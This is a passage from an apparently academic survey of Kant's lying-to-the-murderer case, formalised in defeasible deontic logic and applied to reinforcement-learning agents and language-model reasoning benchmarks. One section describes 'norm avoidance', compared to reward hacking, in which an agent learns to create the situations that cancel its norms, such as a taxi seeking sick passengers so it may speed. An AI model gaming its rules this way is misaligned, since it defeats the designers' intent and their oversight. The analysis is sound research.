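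This account does not require the murderer to hide his intentions or to believe the lie, so it avoids both Timmermann's question and Pruss's objection. However, it is unclear how much misconduct it takes to corrupt a practice. Cholbi (2013), in *The Constitutive Approach to Kantian Rigorism*, objects that Schapiro's approach justifies many morally dubious exceptions. For example, if an employer exaggerates the attractions of a job, an applicant might claim that honesty has lost its point and invent a degree. Cholbi prefers a "fine print" approach, in which changing part of an agent's maxim can make an act permissible even though acts of that kind are generally wrong. This puts the exception back into the maxim, where the agent may be able to tailor it to suit herself.

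Other philosophers defend the strict view. Nisenbaum gives a qualified defence of Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who discussed the same case in 1798, independently of Kant. Fichte thinks the householder should tell the murderer that he owes him no answer, advise him to give up his plan, and warn him that otherwise he will take the victim's side. Fichte suspects that philosophers who see no alternative to lying are afraid for their own lives. He thinks evil comes from acting without enough awareness of one's duty, so the householder should try to make the murderer reflect. Nisenbaum argues that Fichte's view leaves good people less powerless than Kant's does. Fichte's approach requires considerable courage, and it depends on a third option that Kant's stipulation excludes.

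A machine may be able to refuse to answer more often than a person can. Korsgaard explains that a refusal arouses suspicion because people normally answer such questions, and that it would not in a society where refusals were common. If a household assistant never told callers who was in the house, its refusal would give the murderer no information, and its designers could hold it to a strict duty not to lie without making it betray anyone. The four encodings below concern cases where the agent has to say yes or no.

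### The case in four encodings

Let "lie" mean that the householder lies to the murderer. A theory records a violation if it proves both that an agent has a duty and that the agent has not fulfilled it.

| Encoding | What happens to the duty not to lie | Violation recorded | Closest author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger rule wins | It still applies, but the stronger rule defeats it | None | Johnson, Ross |
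| The duty is undercut | It no longer counts | None | Schapiro |
| The ideal is suspended | It remains an ideal but does not bind | A departure from the ideal, but no breach of an actual duty | Korsgaard |
| The lie is a contrary-to-duty obligation | It stays in force beside a duty to lie | The murderer's breach, and in some versions the householder's | None closely |

In the first encoding, the designers rank a rule that requires protecting people from murderers above the rule against lying, as in the case of Ann's refugee. A duty to lie then follows from the theory, and the duty not to lie is only prima facie. Herman's earlier view of protective lies also limits which reasons can defeat the duty not to lie.

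Horty's exclusion suits the second encoding better. A default excludes the duty of honesty when the other person has corrupted the exchange. The householder then has no duty to avoid lying and, as far as honesty is concerned, nothing to regret if he lies. He ought to lie only if another default requires him to protect his friend. Cholbi's objection concerns the premise of the excluding default, which the designers must restrict if they don't want every exaggeration to cancel the duty of honesty. Constant would instead write "has a right to the truth" into the duty itself, so the duty would never apply to the murderer.

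Korsgaard's theory needs a second kind of duty. Let the subscript I mark an ideal duty and O an actual one:

```
i1: →_I ¬lie
t1: ⇒_C ordinary
t2: tool_of_evil ⇒_C ¬ordinary
b1: I¬lie, ordinary ⇒_O ¬lie
a1: friend_in_danger ⇒_O lie
u1: fails_test →_O ¬lie
t2 > t1,  b1 > a1
```

Conditions count as ordinary unless honesty would make the householder a tool of evil. In ordinary conditions, b1 turns the ideal into an actual duty, which outranks the duty to help. When the murderer asks his question, t2 defeats t1, so b1 lacks a premise and a1 obliges the householder to lie. The ideal in i1 has not changed, so the theory still implies that he falls short of it by lying. Korsgaard thinks regret is appropriate in such cases, but not when the exception is part of a practice, such as the exceptions that everyone who makes promises understands.

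Rule u1 represents the universal law test as a strict requirement. If Pruss is right that this lie fails the test, u1 definitely proves a duty not to lie, whatever the murderer has done, and a1 cannot oppose it. Korsgaard's theory therefore permits the lie only if she is right, against Pruss, that the lie passes the test.

Kant's own view requires only a strict rule against lying, which any lie to the murderer violates. If the designers want to spare the householder blame, they can add a separate rule that does so without permitting the lie, much as Kant spares the man on the plank the death penalty.

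### Whose breach it is

The remaining encoding treats the lie as what the householder ought to do once something has gone wrong. Cottage owners who put up a forbidden fence must make it white because they have broken a rule themselves. But when the murderer questions the householder, only the murderer has broken a rule, by setting out to kill.

The encoding looks promising if its duties are impersonal, that is, if they state what ought to happen without stating who ought to do it. Let "pursuit" mean that somebody is hunting the friend. In the logic of dyadic obligation, the designers could write:

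- O(no pursuit)
- O(no lie)
- O(lie | pursuit)

These are consistent. The best worlds contain neither a pursuit nor a lie, and the best worlds with a pursuit contain a lie. But when the householder lies, the theory implies that the pursuit and the lie each ought not to have happened, without attributing either to anyone.

If an auditor attributes the lie to the householder, she treats him worse than the cottage owner. The owner can comply with every rule by not building a fence. Once the pursuit has begun, the householder violates O(no lie) if he lies and O(lie | pursuit) if he tells the truth. Only the murderer could have prevented this. The impersonal reading thus implies that one person's crime can make another person's wrongdoing unavoidable, which Kant denied.

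Impersonal duties can also require too much. If murders are simply events that ought not to happen, and a world with fewer of them is better, the householder ought to commit one murder when that is the only way to prevent two. Kant's prohibitions instead apply to each agent's own actions, and, as Korsgaard puts it, people are not responsible for managing each other's conduct.

Suppose the designers therefore index each duty to an agent, with m for the murderer and h for the householder:

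```
m1: ⇒_Om ¬pursue
h1: ⇒_Oh ¬lie
x1: Om¬pursue, pursue ⇒_Oh lie
```

In the theory, the pursuit now counts as the murderer's breach. A reparation chain would place any subsequent duties, such as calling off the hunt and making amends, on the murderer himself. The householder's duty therefore needs a separate rule, x1. Such a rule is not unusual, since a court's duty to punish and a bystander's duty to defend a victim also arise from somebody else's breach.

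But h1 still forbids the lie, so x1 doesn't settle what the householder should do. If neither rule outranks the other, they block each other, and he is weakly permitted to lie or tell the truth. If x1 outranks h1, he ought to lie, as in the first encoding, where a stronger rule wins. The designers could also exclude h1, which gives the second encoding, or suspend it, which gives the third. If h1 is strict, it prevails and he must not lie. The murderer's breach can explain why the householder ought to help his friend, but not why he may lie to do so.

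Pruss mentions a principle from Nuel Belnap's logic of agency, that nobody can see to it that someone else sees to something. If this is right, the householder cannot take over the murderer's duty, because he cannot see to it that the murderer refrains of his own accord from killing. The householder can hide the friend, bar the door or lie, but these are his own acts, and his own duties determine which of them he may do.

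The householder's own wrongdoing makes little difference to whether he may lie. Suppose he told the murderer yesterday, for money, that his friend was in town. He now has a normal contrary-to-duty obligation to help his friend. But anyone who thinks he may lie today would have thought so without the betrayal, and anyone who thinks lying is always wrong will say he has to make amends in some other way.

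Kant's essay does contain a contrary-to-duty obligation, but in it the lie is the breach:

```
→_Oh ¬lie ⊗ answer_for_the_consequences
```

If the householder's lie leads to his friend's death, he must answer for it, although the murderer did the killing. Korsgaard explains that a truthful speaker leaves the next decision to other people, whereas a liar tries to make it for them and so becomes responsible for the result. If the law applied this rule to the makers of a household assistant, they would be liable for a death that followed a protective lie but not for one that followed a truthful answer. They would then have a financial reason to build an assistant that gave the friend away.

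## Artificial agents governed by defaults and defeasible rules

So far the household assistant has only worked out what it ought to do. To act on its conclusions, it needs a connection between the logic and the program that chooses its actions. Researchers have built several such connections, mostly for agents that use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error a policy, which assigns an action to every state of its environment. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise the total reward it can expect over time.

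Designers can build a duty into such an agent by restricting the actions it may take or by changing its rewards. The choice of method matters for a perfect duty, because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty.

### The normative supervisor

The normative supervisor, which dates from 2021, puts a theorem prover between a learning agent and its environment. As Neufeld describes it, the supervisor does the following at each step:

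1. It turns the current state into facts, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. It adds the norms, written as rules of defeasible deontic logic, and constraints stating that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. It passes this theory to the prover SPINdle, which derives the prohibitions.
4. It removes the prohibited actions, and the agent takes whichever remaining action promises the most reward.

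If every action violates some norm, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and offers the agent only the least bad. Breaking one strict duty might then score as less bad than breaking several minor ones.

In 2022 Neufeld also used the prover during training. The agent receives a second reward, which depends only on whether the theory for state s forbids action a:

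```
R(s, a) = −1  if the theory for s proves +∂_O ¬a
           0  otherwise
```

The agent can combine the two rewards in a weighted sum, or it can rank them, first keeping only the actions with the best expected compliance and then choosing the most rewarding of those. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties, and proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical. Doubling the penalty, for example, doubles every policy's total, so their order stays the same. But a weighted sum still needs a weight large enough for the penalties to outweigh whatever the agent could gain from a violation.

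### Pac-Man's duty of benevolence

Neufeld tested these methods on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a grid of 15 cells. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food. A special pellet turns the ghost blue for a while, and eating the blue ghost earns 200 extra points. Three norms together forbid eating it: Pac-Man ought to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

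| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Supervisor during play | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked versions gave identical results. With penalties alone, Pac-Man still ate about one ghost every seven games. The supervisor alone prevented this, but Pac-Man played badly because its policy still relied on eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that is stopped only when it reaches private land it may not cross, and has to turn back. With penalties and the supervisor together, Pac-Man ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost at the moment it swallowed the pellet.

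Neufeld then added a rule that explicitly permits eating the blue ghost. The agents trained with penalties again ate 0.851 ghosts per game and matched the agent without norms on every measure. The duty of benevolence was still in the theory, but the permission had removed its only practical effect. If a strict rule with certain premises had forbidden eating the ghost, the permission would have changed nothing.

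A larger maze had a blue and an orange ghost, and Pac-Man could get trapped between the two when both were edible and have to eat one. Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games with the supervisor alone, 34 with penalties alone and 21 with both. Neufeld explains that training teaches Pac-Man to avoid some of these traps, whereas the supervisor reacts only once Pac-Man is in one.

The ranked version never left its starting position in this maze, because it could not violate anything there. Hope observed that an agent can comply with all perfect duties at once by refraining, and this Pac-Man did so by never playing. Ranking compliance first still does not make the duty perfect in Kant's sense. The agent minimises its expected violations, so it would commit one now to avoid two later, unless it discounted the future heavily. Kant's prohibitions do not allow this exchange. The supervisor judges each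 action separately, so it does not make the exchange either, as long as a permitted action remains.

In the larger maze, the permission to eat blue ghosts at first had no effect on the agent trained with penalties, because its description of the game did not distinguish the ghosts' colours. After Neufeld added a feature for each colour, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts per game, but still ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. Designers can add a rule, such as a new duty, to the theory at any time, but a learned policy cannot follow it if the agent's features leave out what the rule is about.

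The penalties also fail to represent contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and ought to do *b* if it does not do *a*, but could also do *c*. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* forbids both *b* and *c*, and each carries the same one-point penalty. In Forrester's puzzle, Smith would have no incentive to kill gently. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties. In 2024 Neufeld and two colleagues published another way of deriving penalties from norms, called restraining bolts, which Waldner and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their work.

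### A shield built from reasons

Someone writes all the supervisor's norms in advance. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed an agent that starts with no moral rules and acquires them from criticism. They object that purely reward-based approaches assume moral quality is a quantity and leave the agent's actions without a clear justification. Their agent derives its duties from a Horty default theory, and a *shield* blocks any action that does not fit them.

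Their example is a robot that has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Suppose the robot has already learned two defaults:

- *wait*: someone is on the bridge ⇒ the robot waits.
- *rescue*: someone is drowning ⇒ the robot rescues them.

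Now one person is drowning on the far side of the bridge and another is standing on it, directly in front of the robot.

1. The robot lists the first moves that would fulfil each duty. A rescue has to begin with a move down, onto the bridge. Waiting allows any other move.
2. No move is on both lists, so the robot adds to its background facts that it cannot both wait and rescue.
3. It has not ranked the defaults, so there are two proper scenarios, one containing *wait* and one containing *rescue*.
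4. It picks one at random. Suppose it picks *wait*. The shield then blocks the move down and leaves the robot free to go left, right or up, to stand still, or to reach into the water beside it.
5. A moral judge, who may be a person or a program, tells the robot that it should have rescued someone because that person was drowning.
6. The robot checks that it has a default from drowning to rescuing, and adds it if not. It then ranks this default above every default in the scenario it acted on, so *wait* < *rescue*.

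The next time this happens, only the scenario with *rescue* is proper, so the robot moves onto the bridge. Wright left such choices to a public authority, whereas here the first choice is random and the judge corrects the result.

### The robot in use

Baum and colleagues left evaluation for later work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version and tested it in simulation. It divides duties into constraints, such as not pushing anyone, and goals, such as rescuing someone. A constraint limits the moves available to the robot while it continues delivering its package. When a goal applies, a separate neural network trained only for rescues takes control and selects exactly one move in each state. This reverses Kant's view that duties to help allow more latitude than prohibitions do.

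The judge was a program with fixed rules, and its feedback taught the robot to rank rescuing above not pushing. After 100 episodes of feedback, Dargasz tested the robot for 1,000 episodes and compared it with one that used only a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing, and had no reasons.

| Over 1,000 episodes | Robot with reasons | Robot with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
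| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The robot with reasons met a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes and pushed someone 44 times, as its ranking required. But in this simulation the robot could let the person on the bridge take a step and still reach the drowning person in time. The robot with weighted rewards had learned this and waited. It made more rescues because it had also learned where a walker regularly fell in, and it stood there until this happened.

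Dargasz defends the ranking by saying that the judge was assumed not to know how long people could stay afloat. In a further test the outcomes were random, and every episode began with the conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed a rescue in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge 456 times. With a 30% chance, it completed 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. The ranking stayed the same because nothing in the theory refers to probabilities. A strict duty is supposed to apply whatever the odds, but here the duty that does so is the duty to rescue, and it overrides a prohibition on harming someone.

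The weighted-reward approach depends heavily on how the weights are set. Dargasz used a published method to calculate how much weight the moral rewards need for the best policy to always be ethical. A weight of 0.53 was enough from one fixed starting position, but covering all positions required 3.56, because the robot may be one step from delivering its package when someone behind it needs rescuing. If the owner made a delivery ten times as valuable, the weight would also have to be ten times as large.

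The reason theory only partly determines what the robot does, because the networks that carry out the duties learn from rewards. The judge expects the robot to stay off a bridge that someone is crossing, but the reward penalises only pushes, so the robot learned to walk onto the bridge and stop just short of the person. The shield blocks a move when a network's estimate of the danger exceeds 0.8. If Dargasz had retrained that network in the random simulation, where a collision has only a 50% chance of pushing someone in, its estimate might have fallen to about 0.5 and the shield would have let the robot collide with people.

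Shields also need to be in place during training. In a simulation where a motionless person blocked one of two bridges, a robot that had trained without the shield kept trying to use the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After training with the shield, it used the other bridge and delivered every time without pushing anyone.

### Whether feedback can demote a perfect duty

Suppose the designers give the bridge robot a default to answer questions truthfully, which they intend as a perfect duty. A passer-by asks it a question while it waits at the bridge, so its scenario contains both *wait* and the truthfulness default. The judge says it should have rescued someone. Under the update rule, *rescue* now ranks above both defaults. If the robot can later reach a drowning person only by lying to a guard at a gate, it will lie, even though nobody has considered whether it may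 lie to save someone.

Contradictory feedback could do more damage. If a second judge says that the robot should have waited, the update adds *rescue* < *wait* to the existing *wait* < *rescue*. Under Horty's definitions, each default then defeats the other whenever they conflict. The only stable scenario is empty, so the shield blocks nothing. The robot could ignore the drowning person and push the other one off the bridge to deliver its package. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work, so they planned to use a program as their first judge.

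The designers could protect the duty by changing the update rule so that feedback never ranks anything above it. They would also have to rank it above every default the robot learns later, because the robot chooses at random between unranked defaults. A simpler method is to put a second, fixed shield in front of the learned one. Feedback could not alter it, and no reward could override it. But with two fixed prohibitions, the robot might reach a state where every move is blocked, and the designers would then need something like the supervisor's choice of the lesser evil.

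### Advisors, and agents that avoid their norms

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, extends Neufeld's approach to several stakeholders who may disagree, such as a user, a manufacturer and the police. In this system, π-NoCCHIO, each stakeholder has an advisor that evaluates arguments about whether a norm applies in the current state. One argument may defeat the norm, and another may defeat that argument and so reinstate the norm. The agent then learns a policy from the advisors' verdicts. Alcaraz tests it in four simulated taxi environments, with norms such as bans on speeding and on stopping on the road. The thesis also provides an algorithm that extracts the arguments from examples of decisions, so that people need not write every exception by hand.

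The thesis also identifies a danger for any learning agent with defeasible norms. If a situation defeats a norm, the agent can learn to bring about that situation to escape the norm. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects rewards without doing what its designers wanted. A taxi that is allowed to speed when carrying a sick passenger could learn to look for sick passengers when it is running late. The ship's robot that goes to sea without a float, expecting to take a passenger's plank, would also be avoiding a norm.

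Avoidance is difficult to distinguish from an innocent change of circumstances, so Alcaraz's test cases vary whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. In some cases, the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by passing through the state that defeats the norm. An agent that enters that state to reach the second goal is not necessarily trying to avoid the norm.

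Norm avoidance gives designers a practical reason to leave some duties without exceptions. In π-NoCCHIO, they could enter a perfect duty as a norm that no argument attacks, so the agent would have no defeating state to look for. They would have to exclude this norm from the extraction algorithm, which could treat lapses as exceptions if it learned from stakeholders who sometimes set the duty aside.

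### Legal rules for a robot arm

Waldner and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that follows rules in defeasible deontic logic. The arm had to push a cube to the opposite side of a nine-cell grid, and they measured how often it kept the cube out of the centre cell, which is normally forbidden. Before each push, the planner considers several sequences of pushes, and a learned world model predicts where each would leave the cube. The system checks these predicted positions against the logic's conclusions, so it can reject an illegal push before the arm makes it.

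Three versions of the planner differ only in how they handle a predicted violation. The first ignores it, the second applies a penalty equal to about seven centimetres of progress towards the goal, and the third rules out the push. Each version made 400 runs.

| Treatment of violations | Cube reached the goal | Cube obeyed the rule about the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
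| Counted as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Removed | 66.2% | 65.5% |

When a violation carries only a penalty, the planner accepts it whenever the shortcut gains more than the penalty takes away. The third version never chose a push that it predicted to be illegal, yet it broke the rule in about a third of its runs, mainly because of faulty perception. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position, the share of runs in which it obeyed all the rules rose from 64.7% to 93%. Without any change to perception, treating the cube as about four centimetres larger on each side raised the share from 64.7% to 88.7%.

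A strict prohibition would not have prevented these violations, because the robot treated predictions as facts, and some were false. The same errors affected the contrary-to-duty rule, which requires the robot to push the cube out of the centre if the cube gets there. For the third version, this rule produced 129 repair duties, 68 of them when the cube was not in the centre.

The result also depends on what counts as being in the cell. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs of the third version by the position of the cube's midpoint instead of its whole area, compliance with the centre rule rose from 65.5% to 94.8%, although the rule itself had not changed. Someone writing a perfect duty for a robot would have to settle such questions, and an engineer could weaken the duty considerably without changing its wording.

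In a second experiment, the researchers added a new rule during each run, requiring the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre when the rule was added, and in 112 of these the change revoked a permission for it to be there. The contrary-to-duty rule got the cube out of the centre by the next step in three-quarters of the 152 cases, and the cube returned to its starting cell in 82% of all runs.

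All the rules in these experiments were defeasible. Adding a defeasible rule would not defeat a strict prohibition whose premises are certain, but a new strict rule could still contradict it. Protecting a perfect duty therefore also requires controlling who may change the rules.

### Duties derived from expected utility

In the systems described above, someone states the duties or teaches them to the agent. An alternative approach derives duties from what would be best. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a logic called expected act utilitarianism, whose central operator expresses that an agent sees to it that something holds. An agent ought to see to it that *p* if *p* holds whenever the agent acts optimally, and the optimal actions are those with the highest expected value. For a reinforcement learning agent, these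 are the actions of the policy that maximises its reward.

If Pac-Man's score were its only source of value, and the best policy always ate the ghost, Pac-Man would have a duty to eat it. Changing the reward could create or abolish the duty. No duty derived in this way can be perfect, because it holds only while the rewards favor it.

Makarova and Abbas avoid this result by keeping the agent's task separate from its norms. They imagine a home care robot whose reward encourages it to finish three jobs quickly: reminding someone to take medication, helping them shower and making breakfast. The fastest order may break the household's customs, such as taking medication after breakfast except on fasting days. They therefore state the norms as a logical constraint, and the robot looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies it. Their algorithm may find a policy that is better than similar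 ones but not the best overall.

Such a constraint is stricter than a penalty because no reward can offset a violation. But it only limits the probability of a violation. For example, a constraint might require the robot to avoid a pit with a probability of at least 0.99. Makarova and Abbas explain that engineers often choose such thresholds by studying how often a system's components fail. A duty not to deceive with a threshold of 0.99 would let the robot accept a 1% chance of deceiving someone whenever this helped it finish breakfast sooner. If the designers set the threshold at 1, the only policies left in an uncertain world might be ones that do nothing, like the Pac-Man that never moved.

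## Language models reasoning with defaults and exceptions

The agents described so far work with rules in a formal language, and several pass those rules to a theorem prover. Most real rules are in ordinary language, which a language model can read. A household assistant built on such a model could decide for itself whether an exception applies, or it could translate the rules and facts into logic and leave the inference to a prover. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mostly on models that have since been superseded.

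### Known patterns of default inference

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tests 28 models on 20 patterns of inference with generics, generalisations such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions. Each pattern has 20 everyday questions and 20 matching ones with invented words such as "zarpies". A typical question asks whether one can defeasibly infer "David has a tail" from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". The model may answer only yes or no. The expected answers come from experts on nonmonotonic logic, and ordinary people do not always agree with them.

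On the uncontroversial patterns, where guessing would score 50%, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, GPT-4 93.5% and Code Llama 34B 6.5%. Newer models have superseded all 28 models tested.

The models did well when a premise said that the individual in question was an exception. Given that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, one should not infer that Tweety flies, and the models got this right 87% of the time on average. They did much worse when the exception was a different individual. Given that dogs have a tail, that David and Chuck are dogs and that Chuck has no tail, one should still infer that David has one. The average score here was 59%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than chance, though most of the larger models did well. A model that makes this mistake about promises might conclude that Ann's promise to someone else has lapsed because Ben has released her from her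 promise to him. Part of the gap between the two scores may have a superficial cause, since a model that answers no whenever a premise contains a negation would get the first pattern right and the second wrong.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering often made them less accurate. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that Frank, a hummingbird, doesn't drink nectar. It wrote that this weakened the inference that Henry, another hummingbird, does, and answered no.

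Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models whether "Chuck is cute" follows *deductively* from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It does not, because the generic allows exceptions, but it does follow if "All cats are cute" replaces the generic. On average, the models answered yes about 75% of the time to both versions. A machine with both strict and defeasible rules needs to tell them apart, and these models mostly did not.

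### Withdrawing a conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests nine models in 900 generated conversations containing 18,390 questions, giving them the facts one at a time. The names are made up so that the models cannot answer from memory. A simplified conversation might start with the rule that heavy blocks are normally on the table and the fact that block A is heavy, and then add that block A is an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether the conclusion holds. In the conversations about default reasoning, it also says whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. A program computes the correct answers from the rules.

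Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for people's tendency to accept evidence for what they already believe and resist evidence against it. To measure something similar in language models, Sadhu and colleagues look at turns where the model has just said that the conclusion holds:

```
bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the conclusion
           − accuracy when the new fact defeats it
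```

A gap of 0 means the model handles both kinds of fact equally well. The table shows some of the results for default reasoning, and its last column covers only conversations in which the correct answer changed.

| Model | Bias gap | Conversations in which it kept its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 19% |
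| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.01 | 3% |

GPT-5.1 responded correctly to only 3.5% of the facts that defeated its conclusion. It did better, with a gap of 0.25, in conversations about inheritance, where a property passes from a class to its subclasses. Newer models have superseded all the models in the table except Gemma 4.

"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this, because a model that repeated "yes" whatever new information it received would also have a gap close to 1, without weighing any evidence. Either way, a machine that behaved like this would fail to withdraw conclusions when it should.

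Some models labelled a fact as counting against the conclusion but didn't change their answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, yet answered correctly about the conclusion after only 20% of them. Labelling also depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the fact's effect before the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%.

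Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-32B. By contrast, many of the older models Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested did worse when they explained their reasoning. Training models to reason may explain the difference. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and still had a large gap, so reasoning at length does not guarantee that a model will revise its conclusions.

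Models show a related weakness when they look for violations of a duty. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one item, a guard is obliged to unlock the door if it is sunny, and the model must choose which of four cards to check. Only "sunny" and "guard leaving" could reveal a violation. Four of the nine open-weight models chose the card showing the guard unlocking the door, which can only confirm that he complied. This single item was chosen to illustrate errors, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

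### Longer arguments

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 1,440 problems involving strict and defeasible rules, rebutting and undercutting. The twelve tasks include finding why an argument fails, identifying which claims survive, and changing a theory so that a defeated claim wins. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45% of the problems completely, Qwen3.8 27B 39% and Gemma 4 31B 27%. DeepSeek's score fell from 57.5% on the five simplest levels to 35% on the five most complex. These models are recent, so age does not explain the scores, though some are fairly small.

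Qwen3.8 27B also solved a larger share of the problems when an argument's strength depended on its last defeasible step (51%) than when it depended on its weakest step (27%).

Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct solutions, and its success on new problems rose from 20% to 53%. But a conventional program can do this work without difficulty once the theory is in formal notation. Deveci and colleagues also compared two separately written argumentation programs on 11,400 evaluations, and the two always agreed on which claims survive. This favours leaving the inference to a prover, provided the model can translate the problem correctly.

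### Translating rules into programs

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements on 6,232 tasks about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. A model either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, for a solver to run. On 251 especially hard tasks, they tested eight general-purpose models that newer ones have since superseded, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

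Neither answering directly nor using Prolog was better on every task. With example programs to follow, o3 calculated 91% of the baggage fees correctly through Prolog, compared with 38% directly. On yes-or-no questions about tax law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 when it answered directly and at most 44 through Prolog. No model got more than 44.4% of the tax calculations right by either method.

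Direct answers were more often wrong, while the Prolog method more often gave no answer because the program didn't run. For a machine with a strict duty, a program that fails to run is safer than a wrong answer, as long as the machine then stops and asks someone. But many programs ran and gave wrong answers. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was encoding facts wrongly, such as a taxpayer's filing status.

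### Choosing a logic for ethical cases

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) varied the logic that the model translates into. Their test set has 103 cases, including 17 on default reasoning and 47 on ethics, mostly medical. In the ethical cases, the reasoner goes from general principles to prima facie reasons, resolves any conflict between those reasons and reaches a final duty. Each case supplies premises, an ethical or factual verdict and an explanation of why the verdict follows. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V1, both now superseded, translates all three, and the prover Isabelle checks whether the verdict follows from the premises and explanation. If the proof fails, the model may revise the explanation up to three times.

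Farjami and colleagues compared four logics:

- First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so the model must add any principles about duties as extra premises.
- KD is standard deontic logic.
- DDLE is a dyadic logic based on a ranking of possible worlds.
- DDL_CJ is Carmo and Jones's logic of actual and ideal duties.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the prover accepted an explanation, with GPT-4o first and DeepSeek-V1 second.

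| Logic | All cases | Common sense (10) | Default reasoning (17) | Ethics (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40 / 43 | 80 / 90 | 71 / 53 | 13 / 15 |
| KD | 78 / 77 | 50 / 70 | 77 / 82 | 77 / 68 |
| DDLE | 51 / 60 | 60 / 70 | 65 / 59 | 38 / 53 |
| DDL_CJ | 75 / 61 | 50 / 40 | 88 / 53 | 83 / 66 |

First-order logic did best on common sense and very badly on ethics. The deontic logics have an advantage on ethics because some of the inference steps are built in. In KD, for instance, an obligation implies a permission by axiom D. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about that inference, so it makes sense to leave it to the logic.

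KD did surprisingly well, given that it rules out conflicting obligations. One case suggests how this was possible. A patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. Respect for his autonomy is a reason not to treat him, and concern for his wellbeing is a reason to do so. The confusion undercuts the first reason, so the verdict is that you ought to treat him. In KD, GPT-4o represented "the benefit is a reason to treat" as a single letter with no internal structure. This keeps the reasons from conflicting in the logic, but nothing connects them to the obligation, and the proof failed.

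The only accepted proof in this case used DDL_CJ. After the first proof failed, GPT-4o added to its explanation that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous, and wrote this as a conditional obligation from which the verdict follows. This turned the undercut into a priority rule. Isabelle can check that the verdict follows from the rule, but not whether anyone should accept the rule. Since the model starts with the verdict and may keep changing its explanation until the proof works, a high score does not show that the system would reject a wrong verdict.

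Inference in all four logics is monotonic, so the proof would remain valid even if we added the premise that the patient had refused the same treatment in writing while healthy. Farjami and colleagues leave default logics and other nonmonotonic systems to future work.

### Losing an exception and inventing one

A model can miss a valid exception, for example by concluding that Ann must keep her promise after Ben has released her. It can also invent one, for example by concluding that she no longer has to keep the promise when nobody has released her and there is no emergency. GPT-5.1 mostly made the first mistake in DERELAB. It rarely gave up a conclusion when it should have, but in the conversations about branching classifications it wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

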